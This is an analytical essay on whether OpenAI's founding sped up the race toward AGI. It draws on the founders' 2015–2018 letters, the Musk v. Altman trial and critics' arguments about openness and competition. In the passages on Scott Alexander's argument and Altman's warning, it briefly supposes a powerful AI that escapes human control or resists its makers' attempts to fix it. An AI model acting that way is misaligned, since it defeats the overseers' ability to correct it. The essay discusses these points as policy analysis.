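# Did the founding of OpenAI speed up the race to AGI?

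## The two laboratories in 2015 and what the question asks

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders wanted a counterweight to Google because they feared that one company would otherwise decide alone how to build and use artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, roughly, AI that does most of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI think the founders made matters worse, because a second laboratory started a race and dangerous systems arrived sooner as a result. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI never existed.

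### DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, and Google bought it in 2014. Google already had a research group called Google Brain, which Andrew Ng and Greg Corrado had started in California in 2011. Its staff worked on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data instead of writing out rules by hand. In 2015 it was one of the best-equipped deep learning teams anywhere because it could use Google's computers. Google owned both groups at that point, but they worked separately until it merged them in April 2023.

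OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory on 11 December 2015 in a press release, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that day for the Future of Life Institute. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever signed it with "the OpenAI team". Sutskever, the research director, had been a research scientist at Google (Fortune, 2015). The co-chairs were Sam Altman, of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Seven other researchers and engineers completed the founding team. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

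Brockman and Sutskever wrote that nobody could easily predict when human-level AI would come within reach. When it did, they wanted a leading institution to exist that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They argued that a nonprofit could do that because it had no shareholders to repay. They encouraged their researchers to publish papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. They did not mention Google or DeepMind. The founders argued for a rival to Google in private letters that became public years later.

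In Conn's copy of the announcement, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on the company's own site, OpenAI (2015), has the same phrase without "safely", a small difference that bears on the safety question.

### Chronology

Most of the dates below come from a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it, a press chronology in Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026), and, for the language models, STL.News' *History of ChatGPT* (2026).

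- 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- 2015: OpenAI's founders announce it as a nonprofit on 11 December.
- 2018: Musk leaves the board in February. OpenAI publishes its charter, a statement of the principles on which it means to develop AGI, and its first GPT model, a system trained to predict text.
- 2019: OpenAI sets up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, with a limit on what investors can earn. Microsoft invests its first $1 billion.
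- 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, a far larger language model than its predecessors.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic, a competing laboratory.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November.
- 2023: Musk founds xAI, another competitor, in March. Google merges Brain and DeepMind in April.
- 2025: OpenAI converts its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit.
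- 2026: Musk loses his lawsuit against OpenAI in May.

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission, but the verdict did not judge OpenAI's history. On 18 May a nine-person jury in Oakland decided after about two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Under their instructions, once the jurors had found the claims out of time, they were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). No court has answered that question, and no party asked a court whether OpenAI had sped up AI. Musk's companies also have a separate competition case against OpenAI in Texas, with trial set for 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas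 de Musk* (2026). For the history of the race, the litigation is mainly useful because it made the founders' letters public.

### Three claims inside one phrase

AGI has no agreed definition. In the 2015 announcement, Brockman and Sutskever described AI reaching "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". The 2018 charter defines AGI by economically valuable work and requires it to outperform people, not just match them. The choice of definition changes when someone will say AGI has arrived, but it matters less to whether OpenAI brought that date forward, as long as the definition stays the same throughout the argument.

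Acceleration means that a given capability arrives months or years earlier than it would have if OpenAI had not been founded. In that counterfactual, Google still owns DeepMind and Brain, chips still get faster, and Altman, Musk and Sutskever spend their time and money on something else. Comparing AI before and after 2015 therefore proves very little. Progress was fast after OpenAI appeared, but deep learning had already begun to produce striking results in the years before, as Brockman and Sutskever pointed out on the day of the launch.

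From here on, a race means a situation in which two or more developers each try to reach AGI first and have a reason to cut time or safety work to do so, whether or not they act on it. In an essay of November 2026, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September to work on safety and security, and that the pause had hurt it competitively. It also said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards. By this definition OpenAI was in a race, even though it slowed down in this case. Late in 2026 Altman used the word himself, calling "the race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing in remarks quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

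When people say that OpenAI accelerated the race, they usually mean some mixture of three claims:

- capabilities came earlier than they would have;
- more developers compete to build AGI;
- each developer has less time for safety work.

Any of these can be true without the others. If Google had doubled DeepMind's budget in 2015 and no new laboratory had opened, capabilities would probably have come earlier, with no more developers than before. If a new laboratory only hired researchers away from an existing one, the way OpenAI hired Sutskever from Google, the field would have one more contestant but the same number of researchers. It might even progress more slowly, since the two teams would repeat some of each other's work.

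The time available for safety work can shrink even if the arrival dates of AI capabilities and the number of developers don't change. Managers at one laboratory may come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is close behind, and shorten the testing before a release. Conversely, a developer that reaches a capability early, but far ahead of everyone else, can use its lead for safety work. Brockman seems to have had the size of the lead in mind when he told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He was objecting to a close finish, and AGI could arrive quite early without one.

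The three claims need different evidence. The claim about earlier arrival needs an estimate in months and some idea of who else was about to do the same thing. Competitors can be counted, but we also need to know which of them would have entered anyway. Time for safety is the hardest to measure. Outsiders can look at how long a company tests a model before releasing it, or at how its safety rules change when a competitor gets ahead, but both measures are imperfect because companies also get better at testing.

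### The founding and the decisions that came after

Much of what people blame OpenAI for happened years after 2015, most importantly its decisions to train ever larger language models, take Microsoft's money, and release ChatGPT to the public. The founding caused these decisions in the trivial sense that OpenAI had to exist to make them, but that is not enough to attribute them to the founding. Otherwise the founders would be responsible for everything anyone at OpenAI ever does.

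A better test compares the chance of the decision with and without OpenAI. Let *p* be the chance of the decision in a world with OpenAI, *q* the chance that somebody else would have taken the same decision at about the same time in a world without it, and *m* the number of months by which the decision brings a capability forward. The founding then accounts for (*p* − *q*) × *m* months of acceleration. As an invented example, suppose a decision brings a capability forward by 24 months, and that in December 2015 it had a 50% chance of happening with OpenAI and a 25% chance without. The founding accounts for 6 of the 24 months. If the founding had made the decision certain, it would account for 18. If Google was sure to do the same thing anyway, it would account for none.

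The formula is crude, since someone else might take the same step a year later instead of never, but it separates two questions that people often merge. The first is whether founding OpenAI was wise, which depends on the chances as they stood in 2015. The second is what the founding led to, which is judged in hindsight, with *p* set to 1 because the decision did happen. In hindsight *q* should also be higher, because if a step paid off for OpenAI, others were probably closer to taking it than they looked.

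The letters that OpenAI published in 2024 give some idea of these chances for each decision. They need to be read with care, because OpenAI selected and redacted them during a lawsuit in which it wanted to show that Musk had supported a for-profit company.

Outside investment looks the most closely tied to the founding. On 20 November 2015, before the launch, Musk told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI says its staff realised early in 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing power. By July, Brockman was proposing to Musk that a for-profit replace the nonprofit in 2018. In January 2018, however, Brockman listed trying "to remain a non-profit" among the ways to keep the moral high ground, and he reported that donors as well as investors were interested. The founders also considered and dropped a public sale of digital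 tokens, and the others turned down Musk's proposal to merge with Tesla. An organisation that meant to keep up with Google was always likely to need a great deal of outside money, but it was much less predictable that the money would come from Microsoft.

OpenAI's original plan did not include large language models. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that big computing clusters were worth having but "play a less important role", and that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now". By June 2017 he had changed his mind about compute and attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Even then, he and Brockman favoured self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against one another, as OpenAI's did in the video game Dota 2. Altman did not report fast progress on language to Musk until December 2018. The founding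 contributed by bringing together the people who later built GPT-3, but nobody in 2015 could have predicted GPT-3 from the announcement. Work outside OpenAI also helped change Sutskever's mind about compute. He credited "many different groups" with making large experiments possible, and the following month he cited recent results from Google and Facebook. This suggests that *q*, the chance of someone else scaling up, was well above zero, though how far above is one of the main points in dispute.

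The link to OpenAI's founding is weakest for ChatGPT. OpenAI released it seven years later, when the company had a for-profit arm and a large corporate investor, and Musk had left. The people running it in 2022 could have chosen to release a chatbot at another time, or not at all. Yet much of the case against OpenAI rests on this release. Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, which relays an article from The Economist, dates the start of the AI boom to it. A critic who blames the founding for that boom has to show that a laboratory set up in 2015 to keep pace with Google was likely to release something like ChatGPT, and that neither Google nor anyone else was about to do so.

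### The two positions and the evidence

Defenders of the founding worry about one company or person deciding how AGI is built and used. Google had DeepMind, Brain, the computers and the money, and defenders think it would have pursued AGI with or without a competitor. A second laboratory would at least give the public, governments and researchers an alternative, and one with no shareholders could put safety and openness first. Defenders can grant that OpenAI brought some capabilities forward and still think the founding was right, if it did so by only a few months and the protection against a single owner was worth more than the lost time. They can also hold this view while regretting what OpenAI became after 2018.

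Critics start from the danger of building a system nobody can control. If that is the main risk, it matters less who builds AGI than whether the builder has time to make it safe, and competition reduces that time. A company far ahead can stop to test, but one with a close competitor loses ground whenever it pauses. Critics also think the effect compounds, because a laboratory founded to check one competitor gives others a reason to found their own, and they point to Anthropic and xAI. Even critics who don't trust Google can think that one developer is easier to slow down, regulate or persuade than several that fear one another. Altman warned of both dangers in a September 2026 post, according to The Free Press Journal. He did not want AI to escape human control, or any one person or firm to end up with too much power.

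Seven kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. The founders' letters from 2015 to 2018 are the best record of what they feared and what they thought a rival would achieve. Published arguments from 2015 to 2023 contain the critics' case and the replies to it. Formal models of races help show when an extra competitor makes developers less careful. Figures for pay, staff, money and compute bear on whether OpenAI added to the total effort or only moved it around. The history of language models, including how Google and other companies answered each release, is the most direct evidence on whether AGI will arrive earlier because of OpenAI. Safety rules and companies' conduct under pressure bear on how much time there is for safety work and whether several laboratories restrain one another. The seventh kind is the alternatives each side assumes when it pictures a world without OpenAI, such as a careful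 Google, a different rival or the same people working elsewhere.

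## Why the founders wanted a rival to Google: the letters of 2015 to 2018

The founders never made their case for a second laboratory in one place. They argued it among themselves in emails and text messages, a few lines at a time. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on the forum LessWrong whose compiler cross-checked every email, holds most of them. The trial of April and May 2026 added more, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) goes through them exhibit by exhibit. Nobody wrote the argument out as a list, but it comes to roughly this:

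1. Nobody can stop people from developing AI.
2. Google is ahead, and without a rival it will probably build AGI first.
3. AGI in the hands of one company or person is the outcome to avoid above all.
4. A nonprofit rival can prevent that.
5. The rival can compete with Google and still put safety first.

### How the letters became public

OpenAI and Musk's lawyers both chose which letters became public. OpenAI complained that the lawyers had "cherry-picked" from the court filings, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*.

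OpenAI's cuts to the letters it published make its relations with DeepMind look calmer than they were, though the company may only have been protecting outsiders' names. In December 2018 Musk wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. OpenAI removed the name when it published the email in 2024, and it left out a follow-up from five days later in which Musk called OpenAI "not a serious counterweight to DeepMind/Google". Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins* includes both the name and the follow-up, taken from the court file. OpenAI's copy of a January 2018 letter from Brockman also lacks his remark that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

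Neither side in the trial had much reason to look for letters about whether OpenAI was speeding up AI. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept the subject of human extinction away from the jury. Delouya, Gold and Maruf (2026) report in *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* that when Musk's lawyer said "We could all die" before the jurors came in one morning, she told him the trial was not about whether AI had damaged humanity. The founders also settled a good deal by phone. Someone may therefore have raised a worry that is missing from the published letters.

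Even a complete set of letters would show only what the founders wanted and expected, not what Google would have done without OpenAI as a rival. People with good motives can still speed up a race. The letters are more useful for judging whether founding OpenAI was wise at the time, because they contain forecasts and doubts written before anyone knew how things would turn out.

### Whether AI would come, and when

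On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator. The project would recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field, and a nonprofit would ensure that the technology belonged to the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

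Altman asked whether AI would come, but not when, or how his own project would affect the timing. Even if AI was inevitable, it could arrive in 2045 instead of 2030, and those fifteen years would matter a great deal to anyone who wants more time for safety research. His premise does support the narrower conclusion that AI would come even if he and Musk stayed out, but he didn't address whether joining in would do harm.

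In June, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI", though he planned to start with only 7 to 10 people. A laboratory able to beat Google would probably also have been able to affect the pace of the field, unless it got ahead purely by hiring away Google's researchers. This weakens the defence that one new laboratory could hardly have changed the date of AGI.

Regulation was the obvious way to slow everybody at once, and the founders considered it. Altman promised in May that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", and by June he and Musk were discussing a public letter about regulation. Altman wanted to wait until the laboratory was running, because he thought more people would then support the letter. Waiting may have been sound tactics, but it meant that the founders added a competitor before they pushed for constraints on competition.

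Before OpenAI had a name or any staff, Altman already wanted someone other than Google to build AGI "first", which is one element of a race. The other, a reason to cut time or safety work, appears in the letters within about a year.

### How far ahead Google was

The founders were right that Google had a large lead. On launch day Musk told the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading deep learning conference. Google had submitted 83, and the strongest universities 20 to 30 each.

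In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of Google's DeepMind "creating a deep mind" within two or three years was below 50% but probably above 10%. Sutskever, who knew the research far better, replied that the field lacked key ideas. DeepMind did not build AGI by 2019, though that doesn't refute a forecast of 10% or so. But Musk was using the forecast to argue for hurry, and Sutskever's reply gave less reason to hurry.

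In the same email, sent two months after the launch, Musk told OpenAI that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and he repeated the advice to Altman in December 2018. This is ordinary prudence for a single company. But if every laboratory follows it, each will believe that the others are closer to AGI than they are and will have a reason to rush even when nobody is near, which makes a race fairly likely.

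### One owner, or the wrong owner

Musk's dislike of DeepMind influenced the name he proposed for the laboratory. In November 2015 he suggested Freemind, because it would make digital intelligence freely available to all, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman thought the name "definitely conveys the right spirit", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. In his December draft of the announcement, Musk wrote that the new organisation would ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". An hour later, Altman wrote in his version that it should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Musk had already told Altman that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent", so the wording also served to recruit. Musk was just as harsh in private, telling Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind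 was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The published letters contain almost no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy. The closest is a July 2018 rumour about staff who distrusted Hassabis. Shivon Zilis, an aide who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, passed it on to him. She had heard it partly from Altman, the head of a competing laboratory.

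At the trial Musk instead traced OpenAI to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who, according to Fortune (2026), had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk was testifying more than ten years after the founding, as a plaintiff who now owned a competing AI company, so his account deserves some caution. If it is right, he feared Google's owners in particular, and a second company with better owners would partly address that fear. The letters mostly express the fear that any single owner would be dangerous, which a second company addresses only if neither company ends up in sole control.

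### How a rival was supposed to help

Altman's answer in June 2015 was for OpenAI to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology. Where the good of the world wasn't obvious, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Giving these decisions to five people is better than giving them to one, but it would still leave power far from distributed.

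Brockman described a different mechanism in March 2016, when a fact checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI wanted the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible. He found the idea appealing because many agents "with about the same capabilities" could "keep any one bad actor in check", though he said he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. He seems to have meant AI in the hands of many users. A single developer could achieve that by giving everyone the same system, so the idea justifies a second laboratory only if the first refuses to share. If the laboratories also had equal capabilities, they would be in a close race, whereas Altman's plan needed a clear winner.

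The most modest argument for a rival was that it would "keep Google honest", as Musk put it to Gabe Newell of the games company Valve in November 2018. An exchange in May 2016 is a small sign that OpenAI had this kind of influence early on. Google's policy staff asked to speak to Brockman, apparently worried that OpenAI would turn the public against closed-source AI. He told Musk that he planned to reassure them and that OpenAI had no problem with companies keeping their work proprietary.

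All three versions were supposed to rest on a nonprofit, but Musk had doubts about that form after a single year. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast", that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up, and that making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake because "sense of urgency is not as high". He had wanted a laboratory free of the usual commercial pressure, but once DeepMind pulled ahead he saw the lack of pressure as a handicap. This is the clearest case in the letters of competition weakening a founding safeguard.

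### The letter of 20 September 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders were planning a for-profit company, and they disagreed over how much of it Musk would control. In late August, after a long talk with Brockman and Sutskever, Zilis told Musk that their one firm condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power over the company spread more widely after the first two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and said they should go start a company.

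The talks continued anyway. In September an ownership table that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and the other three founders about 11% each. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He pictured a board that would grow to 12 members, or 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world", by which point he would have about a quarter of the influence.

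A week later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they had made a mistake. They had not thought seriously about what success would mean for the world, because doing so had seemed "hubristic". They now saw that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. They cited his demand to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he had told them he hated being a chief executive. Whatever he intended now, they expected him to keep his power once the company made real progress. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they disagreed because a company on its way to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it.

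Then they applied the founding argument to Musk: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They said it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, when they could design one that avoided the possibility.

They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

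Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. These times come from the court copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*; OpenAI's version shows the same time for all the replies.

The letter weakens the fourth premise, that a nonprofit rival prevents sole control. Suppose that whoever reaches AGI first gets a decisive lead. Let *w* be the chance that the new rival wins, *g* the chance that Google would use a win to rule alone, and *r* the chance that the rival would. The risk of a dictatorship is then (1 − *w*) × *g* + *w* × *r*. To use invented numbers, suppose Google's chance of abusing a win is 20% and the rival wins 30% of the time. If the rival's chance of abuse is 10%, founding it lowers the total risk from 20% to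 17%. If its chance is 30%, founding it raises the risk to 23%. In a winner-takes-all contest, a rival reduces the danger only if it is less likely than Google to abuse a win. The founders assumed in 2015 that they were, but 21 months later two of them no longer took this for granted.

A second laboratory does some good, even with a dubious owner, if it prevents anyone from getting a decisive lead, because each company then limits what the other can do. But Altman had planned for OpenAI to come first, and Sutskever wanted it to have an "overwhelming hardware advantage", so the founders were not aiming for a tie.

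Defenders can point out that two researchers told their most important backer in writing that he should not have the power he wanted, and he didn't get it. This was a check on concentrated control, but it depended on the consciences of two people and hardly at all on the nonprofit form, which they had been negotiating away.

The trial also revealed Brockman's private notes, which make the motives look more mixed. In September 2017 he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, according to another article in Fortune (2026). He thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". In another entry he wondered whether the founders really wanted to "bring elon to control of the AGI". He testified that the money was a "secondary consideration". The letters don't establish how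 much each motive mattered, but for the question of a race this may not be important, because fear of a dictator and the desire to be rich were both reasons to keep OpenAI independent and make it grow.

### Safety while competing

In June 2015 Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and the founders planned to enforce it with a veto. In October he proposed a Safety Board to hold a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released technology that might threaten humanity. These rules would have controlled what OpenAI released, but not how fast it worked or how its competitors responded to news of its results.

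Musk pushed for speed. In February 2016 he asked for "a high sense of urgency" and for something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people around the world would take notice. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed in order to be "in the business of building safe AGI": the best AI results each year, more chips, more staff and the hardware advantage. He did not list safety work. He may have thought that the leading laboratory could decide how careful to be, since he hoped for "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". That is a reasonable argument for trying to lead, but it works only for the laboratory that succeeds, and Musk considered OpenAI hopelessly behind.

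Brockman gave the most thought to the conflict between racing and safety. In the January 2018 letter in which he refused a "down-to-the-wire race", he also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan for people who would sooner live under communism than fight a nuclear war. Here it implies that letting Google win is better than racing to destruction. This contradicts the third premise, that sole control is the worst outcome, which would justify almost any race to avoid it. If extinction is worse, the founders needed to know how much a second laboratory would increase that risk, and they had never worked that out.

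He also told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. In the same letter he proposed to expand from 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later and to build a "massive AI data center". Hurrying would have done little harm if his safety forecast had been right, but nobody had solved safety by 2021, and OpenAI was still pausing training for safety work in September 2026.

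Some staff challenged Musk on this in person. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* reports that he called an intern, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" at a company meeting for challenging him over AI safety, and that colleagues later gave Achiam a trophy of a golden donkey's backside. They included Dario Amodei, then a team lead for AI safety and later a founder of Anthropic. The story mainly illustrates Musk's temper, but it also suggests that people inside OpenAI doubted the fifth premise while he was still there.

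### Whether anyone worried about starting a race

Nobody in the published letters asks outright whether founding OpenAI would itself start a race or bring AGI forward, though the founders came close several times. In November 2015 Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Within three weeks, on the morning of the launch, Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to his new recruits "to try to kill it". In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. He described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI and added in brackets, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". Hassabis had warned Musk that January that OpenAI's openness might make the world less safe.

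Karpathy came closest to saying that OpenAI was speeding up Google. In January 2018 he told Musk that a laboratory that could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a far larger scale. He was arguing for tying OpenAI to Tesla, his employer, so he had an interest in the conclusion. In July 2017, Sutskever had reported, apparently as good news, that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. This is one documented case of DeepMind using OpenAI's work, though the letters don't show how much time it saved.

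Musk noticed a similar effect with China. After reading about Beijing's AI plans in July 2017, he wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". By that reasoning, developing less would leave China less to obtain. He and Brockman instead concluded that OpenAI should change course, and Brockman sketched a path from nonprofit to a for-profit with its own hardware and finally to a "government project".

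When the founders did write about a race as a danger, they meant its final stretch. Brockman objected to a close finish, and the charter OpenAI published that April covers "late-stage" competition. Neither text discusses the effect of another competitor entering years earlier.

Musk testified that he had started no AI company until 2023 because he feared that AI might do more harm than good, according to Jacobs in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails*. This is hard to reconcile with his November 2018 message to Newell, in which he wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead".

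Zilis is the only person in the letters who argues for slowing anyone down, and she wanted to slow a competitor. In February 2018, around the time Musk left the board, she texted him that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down", and that Musk underestimated his own ability to do it. Musk doubted that he could do so "in a meaningful way". They agreed to talk about it by phone that evening.

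## The critics' argument and the replies to it, 2015 to 2023

The founders' letters hardly touch on whether a second laboratory would do harm, but outsiders were raising the question within a week of the launch. They made two objections, which people often confuse. The publication objection is that giving research away helps whoever is least careful with it. The race objection is that a second laboratory close behind the leader makes both hurry, even if neither publishes anything. The difference matters because OpenAI could answer the publication objection by keeping its work secret, but secrecy can make the race worse. Rivals who can't see one another's progress have to guess at it, and Musk advised OpenAI to guess high.

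### Publishing and the careless developer

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* appeared on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. It begins with a parable about people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a version that anyone can build from car parts, though it destroys half the planet if the builder makes a mistake, and send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but within a week the world has blown itself up.

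Alexander then imagines a race between "Dr. Good", who will test an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he doesn't stop to test. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the danger and work for Dr. Good, giving him enough of a lead to test properly. If Dr. Good publishes his designs, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download and run them while Dr. Good is still testing, and the most careless person in the world then decides how fast AI moves.

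This argument depends on two assumptions, which Alexander states openly. The first is a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak to superhuman AI so fast that nobody has time to correct mistakes. He argues for it by analogy with evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Researchers might likewise need only a few basic principles before more computing power carried AI past human intelligence. The second is that control is hard, so a powerful AI may pursue something its makers didn't intend and resist their attempts to fix it. Alexander agrees that OpenAI's approach makes sense if AI progresses slowly and is easy to control.

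The years since 2015 fit the first assumption only partly. Researchers did get a long way by adding computing power to a few basic principles, but it took years and a lot of money. Each language model was a step up from the last, and none went from the intelligence of a cow to superhuman intelligence in a month. This doesn't tell us whether the later stages will be as gradual.

Alexander also asked what the founders were afraid of. If they feared a monopoly, he noted that competitors had overtaken Microsoft despite its monopoly with Windows. If they feared a company growing more powerful than the state, he expected governments to step in unless AI improved too quickly for them to react. He thought even rule by Google would be far less bad than the destruction of the human race. This reverses the founders' premise that sole control is the worst outcome, and Brockman came round to much the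 same ranking in January 2018. Alexander's argument is weakest where it relies on governments, which he himself expected to fail if AI improved very fast and still obeyed its owner. In that case the founders were right to worry about who the owner was, though Alexander thought it would be an even worse time to give the research away.

Alexander was also attacking a broader promise than the founders privately intended to keep. He quoted the version of the launch announcement that lacks the word "safely", and Altman's remark to the journalist Steven Levy that "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Yet in June 2015 Altman had written to Musk that they would have an ongoing conversation about what to open-source and what not to, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In March 2016 Brockman told *Wired*'s fact checker that giving research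 away was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. These reservations answer part of Alexander's criticism, but they also make the public promise look careless.

Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander directly. He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects, and he expected the first human-level AI to need large computing resources. If that is right, a lone Dr. Amoral can't do much with a downloaded design, and the projects to worry about are big ones that openness would help to expose. Hibbard seems to have been right about the cost, which OpenAI's own staff put in the billions by 2017. But the organisations best able to use OpenAI's papers were rich companies like Google, as Karpathy warned Musk in 2018, so OpenAI's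 openness was more likely to help its strongest rivals than a lone bad actor.

Openness also comes in degrees. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people working on AI safety disagreed, and she asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He thought the short-term effects looked mostly good but the long-term effects were much harder to judge.

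### The letter from DeepMind and Sutskever's answer

Alexander's post reached OpenAI's founders through their main competitor, Demis Hassabis. On 2 January 2016 he wrote to congratulate Musk on landing a rocket, and added that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to the post and asked for Musk's counterarguments. OpenAI removed the sender's name when it published the exchange in March 2024, but the trial copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) names Hassabis.

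Hassabis ran the laboratory that OpenAI meant to catch, so he had an interest in persuading it to give up its openness, its main attraction for recruits. But self-interest doesn't fully explain his warning, because DeepMind was as well placed as anyone to use what OpenAI published, and by 2017 it was using one of OpenAI's algorithms. In this letter he objected to giving the technology away and said nothing about the existence of a second laboratory.

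Musk forwarded the letter to his colleagues six minutes after it arrived, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He fairly summarised the argument that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He didn't dispute it. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, which did not require sharing the science. He added that sharing everything was still right for the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

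OpenAI released these emails to show that Musk had agreed to a less open laboratory, and on that narrow point they support OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported them alongside his lawsuit, in which he complained that OpenAI had in effect become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft.

Sutskever's plan is less satisfying as a reply to Alexander. It protects the world from Dr. Amoral only if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close to AGI, and a hard takeoff gives little warning. Work that OpenAI has already published stays public, and Sutskever himself said OpenAI published it to attract staff. The plan also doesn't address a race, which a switch to secrecy could make worse at the most dangerous moment. Still, OpenAI did roughly what he had described. In 2020 it withheld the trained weights of GPT-3, the file that anyone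 would need to run the model themselves. By then the case against openness rested mainly on what OpenAI had taught other developers.

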